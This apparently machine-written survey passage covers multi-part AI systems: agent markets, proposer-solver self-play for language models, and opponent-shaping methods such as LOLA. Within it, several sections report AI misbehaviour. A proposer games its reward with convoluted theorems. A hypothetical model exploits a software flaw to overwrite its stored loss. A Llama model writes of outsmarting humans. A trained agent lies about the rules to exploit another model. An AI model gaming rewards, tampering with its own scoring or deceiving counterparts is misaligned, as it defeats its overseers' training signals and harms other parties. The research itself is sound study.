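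They also find that a market can do the same calculation as backpropagation, the standard method for finding the gradient, or slopes, of a network's loss. In the special case where the connections between buyers and sellers are fixed and prices are stable, a part can price its inputs from the prices of its outputs. For example, a part that turns one unit of iron into three nails worth 2 each should offer 6 for the iron. Repeating this from the final consumers back to the raw materials gives local prices that contain the same information as the gradient of a single objective. Demski similarly describes backpropagation as the correct version of what the bucket brigade attempted.

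Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a market of language-model agents. All use the same frozen model and differ only in their prompts, which specify when each may act and what it should do. The highest bidder acts and pays its full bid to the previous winner. Agents also pay rent. The system removes those that go bankrupt, replaces them with revised versions, and makes modified copies of the wealthiest. Each new agent gets a fixed bid slightly above its current competitors', so it wins at least one auction and then has to earn enough to avoid bankruptcy.

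This design uses Holland's payments again, so Chang and colleagues' theorem does not apply. It also has the weakness in Grefenstette's example, because an agent with a permanent bid pays the same in every situation where it may act. Parasites could therefore survive unless the learned prompts distinguish situations where an agent is useful from those where it is not.

In its best run, a market of agents limited to short outputs improved from 15.9% to 57.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its average was 43.9%, below the 51.9% scored by a single unrestricted agent using the same model. On questions about company finances, the market averaged 52.5% and a single agent scored 45.0%. Without the auction, the market's average fell only to 48.0%, but it fell to 33.5% when Qi and colleagues stopped making modified copies of successful agents, and to 26.0% when they stopped replacing failed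 agents with revised versions. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from selecting and rewriting prompts rather than from the auction.

Qi and colleagues also tested whether one agent would take over by adding a generalist with access to all the tools to a market of specialists with one tool each. The number of generalists rose briefly and then fell back to one, while some groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents. In this case, competition kept the parts separate even though one agent could have attempted the whole task.

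### Countries as single agents

Votes can also combine separate interests into one decision. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. Jørgensen and colleagues then lowered a for many citizens by varying amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and calculated the new equilibrium among all the voters.

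The simpler model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, Aq − Bq² − DQ². Its best response is

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q.

Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how changes in the citizens' preferences should change A/B for each country. They used 1,000 sets of changes for training and 500 others for testing, and compared the network's predictions with a baseline that assumes pollution stays the same. The errors in the table are summed over the five countries and averaged over the test cases.

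| Voting method | Error of the one-agent model | Error of the baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

A country with three citizens shows how the methods differ. If we ignore the other countries and set b to 0.1 for everyone and a to 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the citizens' favourite levels of pollution are 2, 2.5 and 4.5.

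Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting extends the second-price auction to group decisions. Citizens report their preferences, and the country chooses the level with the highest total utility, which is 3 in the example. In the standard version, each citizen pays for the loss that their vote causes the others, which makes honest reporting the best choice. The third citizen's vote raises pollution from 2.25 to 3, which lowers the other two citizens' total utility by 0.11. After paying this amount, the third citizen has a utility of 1.69. Exaggerating a from 0.9 to 1.5 would raise pollution to 4, but the payment would rise to 0.61 and the citizen's utility would fall to 1.39.

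The country's total utility has the same form as a citizen's, with A, B and D each summed over all citizens. The one-agent model is therefore exact by construction, and the remaining error of 0.062 comes from the network's imperfect estimates.

Under median voting, the three citizens choose a pollution level of 2.5, the middle of their three favourites. If a tax lowers the third citizen's favourite from 4.5 to 3, the result does not change, whereas Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting would lower pollution from 3 to 2.5. The one-agent model cannot match median voting exactly because it keeps D/B fixed, while a country's response to world pollution can change when a different citizen is in the middle. The network has to compensate by adjusting A/B.

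A random dictator in the example would choose 2, 2.5 or 4.5 with equal probability. In any one draw, the country acts exactly as a single agent because it follows the dictator's preferences. But the next draw may pick a dictator with a different goal, and no single value of A/B can predict which. The model did worse than the baseline even though Jørgensen and colleagues gave it the average of the citizens' ratios d/b instead of making it estimate D/B. Some of this error comes from the randomness of the draw. The formal definition of abstraction compares probabilities of outcomes, so a model of one agent with a randomly drawn goal might do better by that measure.

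Jørgensen and colleagues describe the simulation as a proof of concept that puts simplicity before realism. The citizens' preferences come from fairly narrow ranges, so many citizens are close to the median, and a small change in who is in the middle has little effect on the result. In a country divided into two camps, the same change could move the result from one camp's favourite to the other's.

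The low error under median voting is also weaker evidence of a collective agent than it looks. When the network set one country's A/B, it received the changes for the citizens of every country, and the right values of A/B can reproduce any pollution levels exactly. For example, if a country pollutes 2.5, the world pollutes 10 and D/B is 0.1, an A/B of 7 reproduces that country's pollution. A flexible enough network could therefore fit any deterministic voting method, whether or not the countries behave like agents. A stricter experiment would let each country's goal depend only on its own citizens, so that the model had to predict the country's reaction to other countries from its best response alone.

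## Task proposers and task solvers in language-model self-play

The composites described so far work on tasks from outside, such as a debate question or a maze. Some language-model systems write their own tasks. One part, the proposer, sets a problem, and another, the solver, attempts it. The solver earns a reward for succeeding, and the proposer earns one for problems that are hard for the solver but not impossible, so their interests are partly opposed. Researchers hope such systems can keep improving without new problems written by people.

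### PAIRED and its two solvers

A proposer that got more reward whenever the solver did worse would set impossible tasks. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by adding a second solver. Its system, PAIRED, predates self-play with large language models and trains agents to navigate mazes. The proposer, called the adversary, places the start, the goal and the obstacles. Two solvers, the protagonist and the antagonist, then try the same maze, and the adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's.

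If walls enclose the goal, both solvers score 0 and the adversary earns 0. If the antagonist scores 0.9 and the protagonist fails, the adversary earns 0.9. Solvers score higher for shorter routes, so the adversary does best with the easiest maze that only the antagonist can solve. Once the protagonist learns to solve such mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

The antagonist also earns this difference, and the protagonist earns its negative. Neither solver can control the other's score, so each learns to maximize its own. Only the adversary has an incentive to widen the gap. Dennis and colleagues prove that if the adversary and antagonist jointly play a best response at a Nash equilibrium, the protagonist minimizes its worst-case regret, which is the amount by which the best possible policy would beat it in a given maze. The theorem does not guarantee that training reaches such an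 equilibrium.

On an unfamiliar labyrinth, PAIRED's protagonist succeeded in 40% of trials. A protagonist trained against an adversary that only tried to lower its score succeeded in 10%, and one trained on random mazes never succeeded. On a harder maze, PAIRED's protagonist succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two never did. Each figure comes from only 50 trials across five training runs.

### The rewards in Absolute Zero and R-Zero

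*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the proposer according to the solver's success rate, s, so it needs no second solver. The proposer receives 1 − s if the solver succeeds in some attempts but not all, and 0 otherwise. The tasks involve short Python programs. The solver predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits some examples. Running the programs gives the right answers, and a filter rejects programs that crash or give different outputs on two runs.

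Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used mathematics questions, which have no such automatic check. The solver answers each question ten times, and its most frequent answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that match it, the proposer earns

1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. The table compares the two rewards, before any penalties, with the reward of a fully opposed proposer.

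| Solve rate | Fully opposed proposer | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | Variance of the solver's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is the variance, s(1 − s). Huang and colleagues chose a reward that peaks at s = 0.5, where this variance is highest, because in earlier theoretical work the variance sets a lower bound on how far the solver still is from the best policy.

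Absolute Zero estimates the solver's true solve rate, s, from n attempts at each task, and the number of attempts affects how hard the proposer makes its tasks. The proposer's average reward is (1 − s) − (1 − s)ⁿ, which is highest at a solve rate of about 0.26 with eight attempts and about 0.17 with 16. If the reward used the true solve rate, it would be highest for tasks that the solver almost never solves. With an estimate, the proposer earns less on these tasks because it gets nothing when the solver fails every attempt.

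In R-Zero, the "solve rate" p measures agreement among the solver's answers, not their correctness. It can't reach zero, since ten different answers still give a p of 0.1 and a reward of 0.2. A badly worded question can also earn the full reward of 1 if the solver's answers split evenly between two wrong ones. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), which builds on R-Zero, makes the related criticism that uncertainty is an unreliable guide to whether a problem would help the solver learn to use tools.

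### When the proposer's and solver's interests meet

A higher solve rate always raises the solver's reward and always lowers the reward of a fully opposed proposer. In Absolute Zero, it also lowers the proposer's reward, except when the solver goes from never solving a task to solving it occasionally. In R-Zero, a higher solve rate raises both rewards up to a rate of 0.5, and only above that does it lower the proposer's reward while raising the solver's.

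A simple model shows how this affects learning. Let a be the solver's skill, d the difficulty of the tasks, and

s = 1/(1 + e^(d − a)).

The solve rate s rises with the solver's skill at a slope of s(1 − s), the quantity in the table's last column, so the solver learns fastest when it succeeds half the time. A fully opposed proposer's reward rises with difficulty at the same slope. If skill and difficulty both start at 0 and the solver and proposer learn at the same speed, skill and difficulty rise together forever, while s and both rewards stay at 0.5. The cross-terms of J are s(1 − s)(1 − 2s) and its negative. They have opposite signs unless s is 0, 0.5 or 1, so the pair fails the single-function test, even though skill and difficulty don't circle here.

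If the fully opposed proposer learns faster than the solver, tasks get harder faster than the solver improves, the solve rate falls toward zero, and the solver almost stops learning. R-Zero's reward corrects this by drawing the proposer back to tasks with a solve rate of 0.5. With eight attempts, Absolute Zero's reward draws the proposer to a solve rate of about 0.26, where the solver's slope is still about three quarters of its maximum. Neither proposer is rewarded for the solver's progress, but both earn the most from tasks the solver can learn from.

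A proposer can also be rewarded directly for that progress. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes SOAR, an earlier method that trains a copy of the solver on a group of proposed tasks and tests it on other problems before and after. If the copy's accuracy rises from 10% to 13%, the proposer receives a reward of 0.03. This aligns the two components' objectives, but measuring progress takes a lot of computation. In the *CompassPlay* reimplementation, each step of SOAR needed 16 short training runs, and 20 steps took 109 GPU-hours. *SWE-growth* (2026) instead selects software tasks by the gap between a teacher model's results and the current student's, a comparison similar to PAIRED's.

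### Gains in mathematics and coding

Absolute Zero raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although the model trained only on programs. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best comparable model trained on human-supplied problems. Larger models gained more. After 200 steps, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models were still improving on tests similar to their training tasks, while a 3-billion-parameter model had levelled off.

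R-Zero raised the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 42.6 to more than 49 in three rounds. The solver reached only 45.0 with questions from an untrained proposer, so training the proposer accounted for more than half of the gain.

In Absolute Zero, the proposer's reward mattered less. For a general 7-billion-parameter model, the overall average score rose from 39.8 to 46.8 with both rewards and to 45.4 with the solver's reward alone. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of training the proposer, because one network plays both roles and training the solver also changes the proposer.

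### One network or two

Zhao and colleagues write the training objective of their shared network in the form of a single objective for the whole composite, the proposer's reward plus λ times the solver's. On any task that the solver sometimes solves, with success rate s, the proposer's reward is 1 − s and the solver's expected reward is s. With λ = 1, the expected sum is therefore 1 whether the solver succeeds 10% or 90% of the time.

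Training still improves the solver because each role's reward is credited only to the text written in that role, as in debate with a shared network. The solver's update does not account for the way greater skill lowers the proposer's reward, which makes this a blocked gradient. Without the block, a network trained on R-Zero's rewards would learn to fail half of its own tasks, because the two rewards sum to 1.5 at a solve rate of 0.5 and only 1 at a solve rate of 1. Sharing weights therefore does not make the composite an optimizer of the summed reward, which is an advantage here.

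R-Zero trains its proposer and solver as separate networks that start as copies of the same model. Each learns while the other stays frozen. Huang and colleagues compared this design with one in which both roles share a network. In the table, label accuracy is the share of the solver's majority answers that were correct.

| Round | Score, two networks | Label accuracy | Score, one network | Label accuracy |
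|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

The shared network did worse in every round and began to decline after the first. Huang and colleagues suspect that a network is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. Absolute Zero may avoid this problem because its answers come from Python. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) also uses one network for both roles, which differ only in their prompts and rewards, and verifies the proposed problems with separate optimization software.

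Using separate networks for the proposer and solver makes it easier to tell what training rewarded in the final model. Training never rewarded R-Zero's solver for setting hard questions, and the developers can discard the proposer. The Absolute Zero model, however, has learned both roles.

### Zero-sum games without a proposer

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used fully opposed rewards by having a language model play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a resource negotiation game against itself. Each move sets the opponent's next problem, so no separate proposer is needed. A player can't win by inventing an impossible task, because the rules limit how hard the problem can be and the model plays both sides of the same game.

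One network plays both sides, and training subtracts each side's average reward from the reward it receives in a game. Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and the first player wins 60% of games and loses the rest. The averages are then 0.2 and −0.2, so a win counts as 0.8 for the first player and 1.2 for the second. Without these separate averages, the model's reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%.

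With them, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 34.0% to 44.5% on eight tests of mathematics and other reasoning, none of which involved the games. Training the same model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score to only 39.7%. A model that had already learned to reason improved much less, from 60.4% to 61.8%, so some of the first model's larger gain may come from drawing out abilities it had before training.

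The model's win rate against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53% throughout training. Another copy's win rate against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rose from 0% to 62.5%, but that copy gained less on the reasoning tests. As in the model of skill and difficulty, a learner can improve steadily while its reward stays flat. Self-play showed no obvious sign of the circling that zero-sum losses can cause, although a steady win rate would not reveal it.

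### Wrong answers and broken tasks

R-Zero's gains did not last. As its questions became harder, the solver's majority answers became less reliable. GPT-4o's answers served as the standard for checking samples of 200 questions from each of the first three rounds. The accuracy of the majority answers fell from 79% to 69% and then 63%. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did best after one round, while the 4-billion-parameter model did best after three and then declined sharply.

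Wrong labels do not fully explain the decline, since the smallest model got worse when about 71% of its labels were right, while the largest was still improving at 49%. Huang and colleagues suggest that training a model on its own output also reduces its variety or amplifies its biases.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward or the choice of training tasks matters more. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote Python programs and predicted their outputs. The proposer earned 1 − s, even for impossible tasks. In some runs, a filter like the one in Absolute Zero removed programs without a consistent output. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to 67–71%, even when the solver was rewarded for agreeing with its other attempts instead of for being right. Without it, accuracy fell below 1% under every combination of rewards they tried.

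Rewarding agreement taught the solver to give the same wrong answer every time. Once all 16 attempts agree, the reward is at its maximum, so there is no gradient to correct the mistake. With a reward for correct answers, the proposer filled the training set with programs whose outputs depended on chance details of how Python ran them.

Pu and colleagues then let some rejected programs through. When each had a 5% chance of being admitted, test accuracy hardly changed, but the solver's agreement during training had already begun to diverge from the truth. When the chance was 40%, test accuracy was 0.4%. A standard test can therefore miss the start of a collapse that is visible in the training data.

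Even with the filter, improvement did not continue indefinitely. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks qualified for the training set. In one run, progress slowed after about 160 steps and stopped after about 440.

### Hard tasks that teach little

A task can have a definite answer and still be useless for learning. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every proof. They gave the proposer an unsolved problem and asked for a simpler, related one. The proposer's reward was based on 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate, but it received nothing for tasks that the solver always failed or found relatively easy. A third model, the guide, scored each task for relevance and clarity, and the reward was multiplied by that score.

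Without the guide, the proposer learned to write long theorems whose conclusions joined many alternatives with "or". Their share rose above 80%, compared with less than 10% in the original problems. The proposer was rewarded for this kind of difficulty even though it did not help the solver. The solver could learn from more of the proposed tasks, but it solved fewer of the original problems.

With the guide, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually solved more of the 3,323 original problems than a 671-billion-parameter model did with four attempts at each. Its projected final solve rate was 7 percentage points higher than with reinforcement learning on the original problems alone. The guide contributed little to this gain, since removing it lowered the projected rate only from 67.1% to 65.5%. Basing the tasks on unsolved problems seems to have mattered more. When Bailey and colleagues removed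 the guide and also stopped basing tasks on unsolved problems, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

Freezing the proposer worked better than having no proposer, but the solver soon learned to solve every task the proposer wrote. A solver can also stop a proposer from learning. Under one training method, the solver's answers became almost identical from one attempt to the next, so nearly every solve rate was 0 or 1 and the proposer earned almost no reward.

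Other recent work also links these plateaus to a lack of variety. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) found that the variety of R-Zero's questions stops growing early in training, around when the solver stops improving. R-Zero's penalty for repetition compares only the wording of questions within one batch. *R-Diverse* (2026) points out that a proposer can satisfy such a penalty by returning to old questions in later batches, or by testing the same skill in different words. *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) therefore proposes measuring variety by how theorems are related in meaning.

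Using larger models has delayed the plateau but not eliminated it. In *Tool-R0* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, smaller models often stopped improving within a few rounds, while larger ones improved more slowly and for longer. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) argues that once a system has learned what it can from its own tasks, further training only teaches it to imitate itself.

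### Whether the composite pursues general ability

None of these rewards measures general ability, yet scores rise on tests not used in training. The single-agent test helps distinguish this effect from an objective. If someone changed Python so that dividing 7 by 2 and rounding down gave 4 instead of 3, Absolute Zero's solver would learn the new answer, as would a single agent that wanted to predict Python correctly. R-Zero would not respond to a comparable change in the right answers to its questions, because its rewards depend only on the solver's own answers.

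If the developers replaced the mathematics tests with chemistry tests, an agent pursuing high test scores would start practising chemistry. Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPIRAL would continue exactly as before, because the test results never enter their rewards. Their general ability rises only while success at their own tasks happens to require skills that are useful elsewhere. When that link weakened in the theorem-proving experiment without a guide, the proposer kept writing convoluted theorems because its reward did not discourage them.

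Zhao and colleagues found that a Llama model wrote during a task that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They describe this as a safety concern. The statement is weak evidence of a goal, because neither role was rewarded for outsmarting people and the model had already learned from a great deal of human writing.

SOAR comes closest to making the solver's ability an objective, because it rewards the proposer for the solver's progress on a chosen set of problems. If its developers replaced those problems, the proposer would get more reward for tasks that helped with the new ones. In the *CompassPlay* reimplementation, the problems came from a pool of about 370 mathematics questions that the original model could not solve, so even this proposer was rewarded for progress on a narrow set.

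## Parts that anticipate how the others will learn

SOAR is unusual in rewarding one part for changing another. In ordinary joint training, each part's update treats the other parts as fixed, even though they keep learning and what they learn next depends partly on that update. Training gives no credit for this influence, so the update contains a blocked gradient even if nobody wrote one into the code.

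Suppose two parts draw on a shared resource in amounts x and y, and each unit earns 12 − x − y. Their rewards are

V₁ = x(12 − x − y) and V₂ = y(12 − x − y).

With ordinary training, both parts settle at 4 and each earn 16. This is a Nash equilibrium, so neither part can gain by moving alone. For example, if the first part moved to 6 while the second stayed at 4, the first would earn only 12. But the second part's best response to 6 is 3, and the first part would then earn 18. At the equilibrium, the slope of the first part's earnings is zero if the second part's choice is held fixed, as in ordinary training, and 2 if the second part's best response is included.

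### Why learning tends to be short-sighted

Demski's essay *Partial Agency* (2019) connects this block to the definition of a Nash equilibrium. A player's strategy affects its payoff directly, through its actions, and indirectly, because the other players know the strategy and respond to it. At a Nash equilibrium, each player maximizes its payoff through the direct effect and ignores the indirect one. In repeated play, ignoring the indirect effect amounts to short-sightedness, which alignment researchers call myopia. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who goes straight more often than a single round would justify can teach the others to swerve, but training for single rounds does not reward this.

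Demski uses the term "partial agent" for a system that optimizes through only some of the paths open to it. Designers sometimes want this. A predictor, for example, should fit its beliefs to the world without changing the world to match them, but it could in principle give a bad answer now that makes later questions easier.

Suppose a predictor combines two sub-models, weighted by their past accuracy. One of them distorts its answer to the first question of each pair. This raises its loss on that question by 0.1, but makes the second question easier and cuts both sub-models' loss on it from 1 to 0.2. The honest sub-model gets the same benefit without the extra loss, so the manipulator's total loss grows by 0.1 relative to the honest one's with every pair. If the loss is logarithmic and the two start with equal weights, the manipulator has less than 1% of the weight after 50 pairs. Demski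 uses the term "parasites" for sub-models that, like the honest one, benefit from another's manipulation. They resemble the parasitic rules in the bucket brigade, but here they are useful because they drive out manipulation.

Demski concludes from such cases that learning processes produce partial agents by default. Learning needs repetition and feedback, so it usually divides experience into episodes, and credit rarely crosses from one episode to the next. Reinforcement learning passes credit backwards over time, but mostly within an episode. Demski does not claim that every learning algorithm works this way.

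### Goals that reach past the block

In the comments on the essay, Wei Dai, a writer on decision theory and AI risk, objected that a gradient block does not determine a trained model's goal. Training might produce a model whose goal is a low number in the memory cell that stores its loss. Such a model would answer all kinds of questions well, so training would not select against it. Once it understood its computer well enough, it could produce an output that exploits a software flaw to overwrite the number.

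Another commenter thought this unlikely, because training should find goals that are simple and refer to the input data. For comparison, evolution gave animals an aversion to pain rather than a wish to spread their DNA, which would require a much more complicated picture of the world. Wei Dai replied that on sufficiently varied data, a model whose goal was a low stored loss would do better than one with a simpler goal, so enough further training might favour it. A third commenter said the goal could also shift after training. A model that aims at accurate answers may learn that they always match the contents of a certain memory cell, and start aiming to match those contents instead.

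Demski accepted that a short-sighted agent might still tamper with the current answer's score, and claimed only that training can favour partial agents "if the rules of the game remain intact". The objection does not refute that weaker claim. It is harder to judge whether training would produce Wei Dai's goal, because both sides relied on intuition about which goals would emerge first.

### Differentiating through the other part's next step

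Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, removed the block for one step of learning. Their method, LOLA, evaluates a part's reward after the other part has taken its next ordinary training step. That step depends on x, so the slope gains a second term. With one parameter per part, the first part changes x by

δ · ∂V₁/∂x + δη · (∂V₁/∂y)(∂²V₂/∂x∂y).

Here δ is the part's own step size and η is the step size it assumes for the other part. The first term is ordinary training. In the second term, ∂V₁/∂y measures how much the first part gains when y rises, and ∂²V₂/∂x∂y measures how a change in x alters the slope that the other part follows. This second derivative is one of the cross-terms used in the single-function test. If it is zero, as in the small debate game, this kind of look-ahead changes nothing.

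In the resource example, the product of the two factors is (−x)(−1) = x. At the equilibrium, with η = 0.5, the extra term adds 0.5 × 4 = 2 to a slope that was zero, so x rises. Against an ordinary learner, the LOLA learner settles at 6 and earns 18, while the other settles at 3 and earns 9.

Foerster and colleagues' main test was the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. In each round, two players who cooperate each receive −1, and two who defect each receive −2. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the other −3. In a single round, cooperating earns a player 1 point less than defecting, whatever the other does. Because this difference is constant, the cross-term is zero and LOLA defects like any other learner.

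In a repeated game, a player can make its cooperation depend on what the other player did. Suppose the first player responds only to the second's last move, and its probability of cooperating is higher by r after cooperation than after defection. By cooperating, the second player loses 1 point now but raises its expected payoff in the next round by 2r. With a discount factor of 0.96, cooperation is worthwhile if r is above about 0.52. An ordinary learner isn't rewarded for increasing r, because the direct effect of cooperating is to lower its own payoff. LOLA's extra term does reward it, because a higher r shifts the other player's gradient toward cooperation.

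LOLA players learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Foerster and colleagues found that, at the end of 50 training runs with exact gradients, LOLA players followed this strategy with a probability of 81.0%, compared with 20.8% for ordinary learners. The average reward per round was −1.06 with LOLA and −1.98 without it. When the players had to estimate the gradients from experience, LOLA's average was −1.17. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the appearance of tit-for-tat surprised the researchers.

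They also paired different learning rules. Second-order LOLA, in the last row of the table, assumes that the other player uses LOLA itself.

| First player | Second player | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA | Ordinary | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| LOLA | Second-order LOLA | −1.14 | −1.17 |

Each player does better by switching from ordinary learning to LOLA, whichever of the two rules the other uses. Against a LOLA player, it does not help to go further and anticipate that the other player is using LOLA. The two cooperating players remain separate agents, since a tit-for-tat player defects as soon as its partner does, and a single agent pursuing the total reward would have no reason to do that.

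### Looking ahead in a GAN

*Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* (Metz, Poole and colleagues, 2016) had already used the same idea. The method computes the generator's loss against the discriminator as it would be after several more updates, and passes the gradient back through those updates. Training the discriminator for longer between generator steps has a different effect, because the generator's updates are still computed as if the improved discriminator were fixed.

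The pure rotation with losses xy and −xy shows why this helps. If the second part takes a step of size 0.1, y becomes y + 0.1x, so the first part's loss after that step is xy + 0.1x². Its slope is now y + 0.2x instead of y, and the added 0.2x damps the rotation much as the gradient penalty did in the Dirac-GAN. After 100 steps of size 0.1, the distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 40%. Without the look-ahead, it grew by 64%. The parts converge even though they are not descending a single function, since the cross-terms are still 1 and −1.

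Metz and colleagues tested the method on three-digit images like those in the R3GAN experiments. With a discriminator a quarter of the generator's size, the generator produced about 31 of the 1,000 combinations in ordinary training, 236 with five steps of look-ahead and 327 with ten. With a discriminator half the generator's size, it produced 628 in ordinary training and 817 with ten steps. A single step seemed to lower the number from 628 to 524, though this difference could be due to chance.

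Unlike in the resource example, the extra term is zero once the discriminator has reached its best response, so looking ahead helps only while it is still adapting.

### When both parts expect the other to give way

In the resource example, a part benefits from LOLA only if the other part doesn't use it. If both use it with η = 0.5, each increases its share until both settle at 4.8. Each then earns about 11.5, compared with 16 under ordinary training.

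Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, found the same weakness in what they call the tandem game. Two riders sit on one bicycle facing opposite directions and pedal with forces x and y. Their losses are

(x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y.

The shared square penalizes the two learners for working against each other, while the last terms reward each for pedalling forwards. Ordinary training stops wherever x + y = 1, where the two losses sum to zero. These points are stable, but LOLA moves away from them. With a step size of 0.1, it stops at x + y = 4/3, where the average loss is 4/9, and the experiments gave the same loss. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour arrogant because each learner accelerates, expecting the other to yield.

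Both the tandem game and the resource example have a potential function, and ordinary training stops at its optimum. LOLA does not stop there, even though the losses are the same. The single-function test therefore has to be applied to the update that the parts follow, because the losses alone do not determine where training ends.

One suspected cause is that LOLA assumes the other part is an ordinary learner, which is false when both parts use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes this mismatch as an inconsistency. Letcher and colleagues also examined a variant called LookAhead, which predicts the other's next step but blocks the gradient through the prediction. They proved that it converges near stable fixed points in every differentiable game if the steps are small enough. In the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, though, LookAhead players mostly defected. Cooperation there required players to account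 for their influence on the other's next step as well as predict it.

Stable Opponent Shaping keeps a variable share of LOLA's extra term. It reduces the share when the term points too strongly against LookAhead's direction, or when the parts are close to a fixed point. Parts trained with it learned tit-for-tat about as well as those trained with LOLA, and reached an average loss of zero in the tandem game.

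### Language models that shape their opponents

LOLA's second derivatives are impractical to compute for large language models, so recent work obtains a similar effect without them. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained two copies of a 2-billion-parameter model to play repeated games. One copy, the shaper, updated its parameters once every five 20-round episodes, while its opponent updated after every episode. The shaper's total reward therefore reflected several of the opponent's updates, so ordinary reinforcement learning could reward it for influencing them.

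In a version of the Prisoners' Dilemma, two ordinary learners ended with 1.00 each per round. A shaper earned 3.96 while its opponent earned 0.10. The shaper cooperated at first, then cooperated less while its opponent kept cooperating. In matching pennies, the shaper won 0.99 per round, although an opponent that chose heads and tails at random could have held it to zero. Giving one player a summary of past moves without the longer training period did not produce these results. The experiments used one small model and games with two options, so they don't show how well larger models would resist shaping.

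In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) wanted to train models to cooperate without letting others exploit them. They first trained several families of models with ordinary reinforcement learning, and all of them became greedier. In a negotiation over coins, agents honestly told each other how much they valued the coins, and then each demanded all the coins.

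Piche and colleagues adapted Advantage Alignment, a method that changes only the credit for each action. The new credit is roughly

A₁ + βPA₂.

A₁ and A₂ measure how much better than expected the action turned out for the agent and for the other player. P is a discounted total of the agent's own earlier advantages, and β sets the weight of the added term. Suppose β is 1 and a generous action has A₁ = −0.5 and A₂ = 2. If the game has gone well for the agent and P is 0.5, the credit is −0.5 + (0.5 × 2) = 0.5, and training reinforces generosity. If P is −0.5, the credit is −0.5 + (−0.5 × 2) = −1.5, and training discourages it, so the formula favours something close to tit-for-tat.

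With the added term, a 7-billion-parameter model earned an average of 2.96 per round in the Prisoners' Dilemma, compared with 1.0 without it. Piche and colleagues then froze the trained agent in the negotiation game and trained a new, self-interested agent against it. The new agent learned to cooperate. When they replaced the frozen agent with OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS-120B, the new agent learned to exploit that model, sometimes by lying about the rules. The method is not yet reliable, since two of eight runs still ended in greedy play, and training failed in all three runs with a model from another family.

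Training both agents on the sum of their rewards is simpler than Advantage Alignment and worked better when the agents played each other. In the negotiation game, agents with the summed reward earned 49.9 each, close to the maximum, compared with 41.6 for agents trained with Advantage Alignment. Against greedy agents, they earned 17.5 while their opponents earned 50.6. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment earned 26.2 against the same kind of opponent, which earned 30.0. A designer who controls every part therefore has little reason to prefer opponent shaping to a shared reward, but a shared reward leaves the parts open to exploitation by outside agents.

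### A shared payoff without a single agent

Parts that share a reward may still not act as one agent. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two parts each choose 0 or 1. Both receive 1 if both choose 0, 2 if both choose 1, and nothing if their choices differ. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 and 1. Two parts that each choose the best response to the other can also stay at 0 and 0, because switching alone would reduce the payoff from 1 to nothing. A model with a single maximizer predicts only 1 and 1, so it is not a valid abstraction of the pair.

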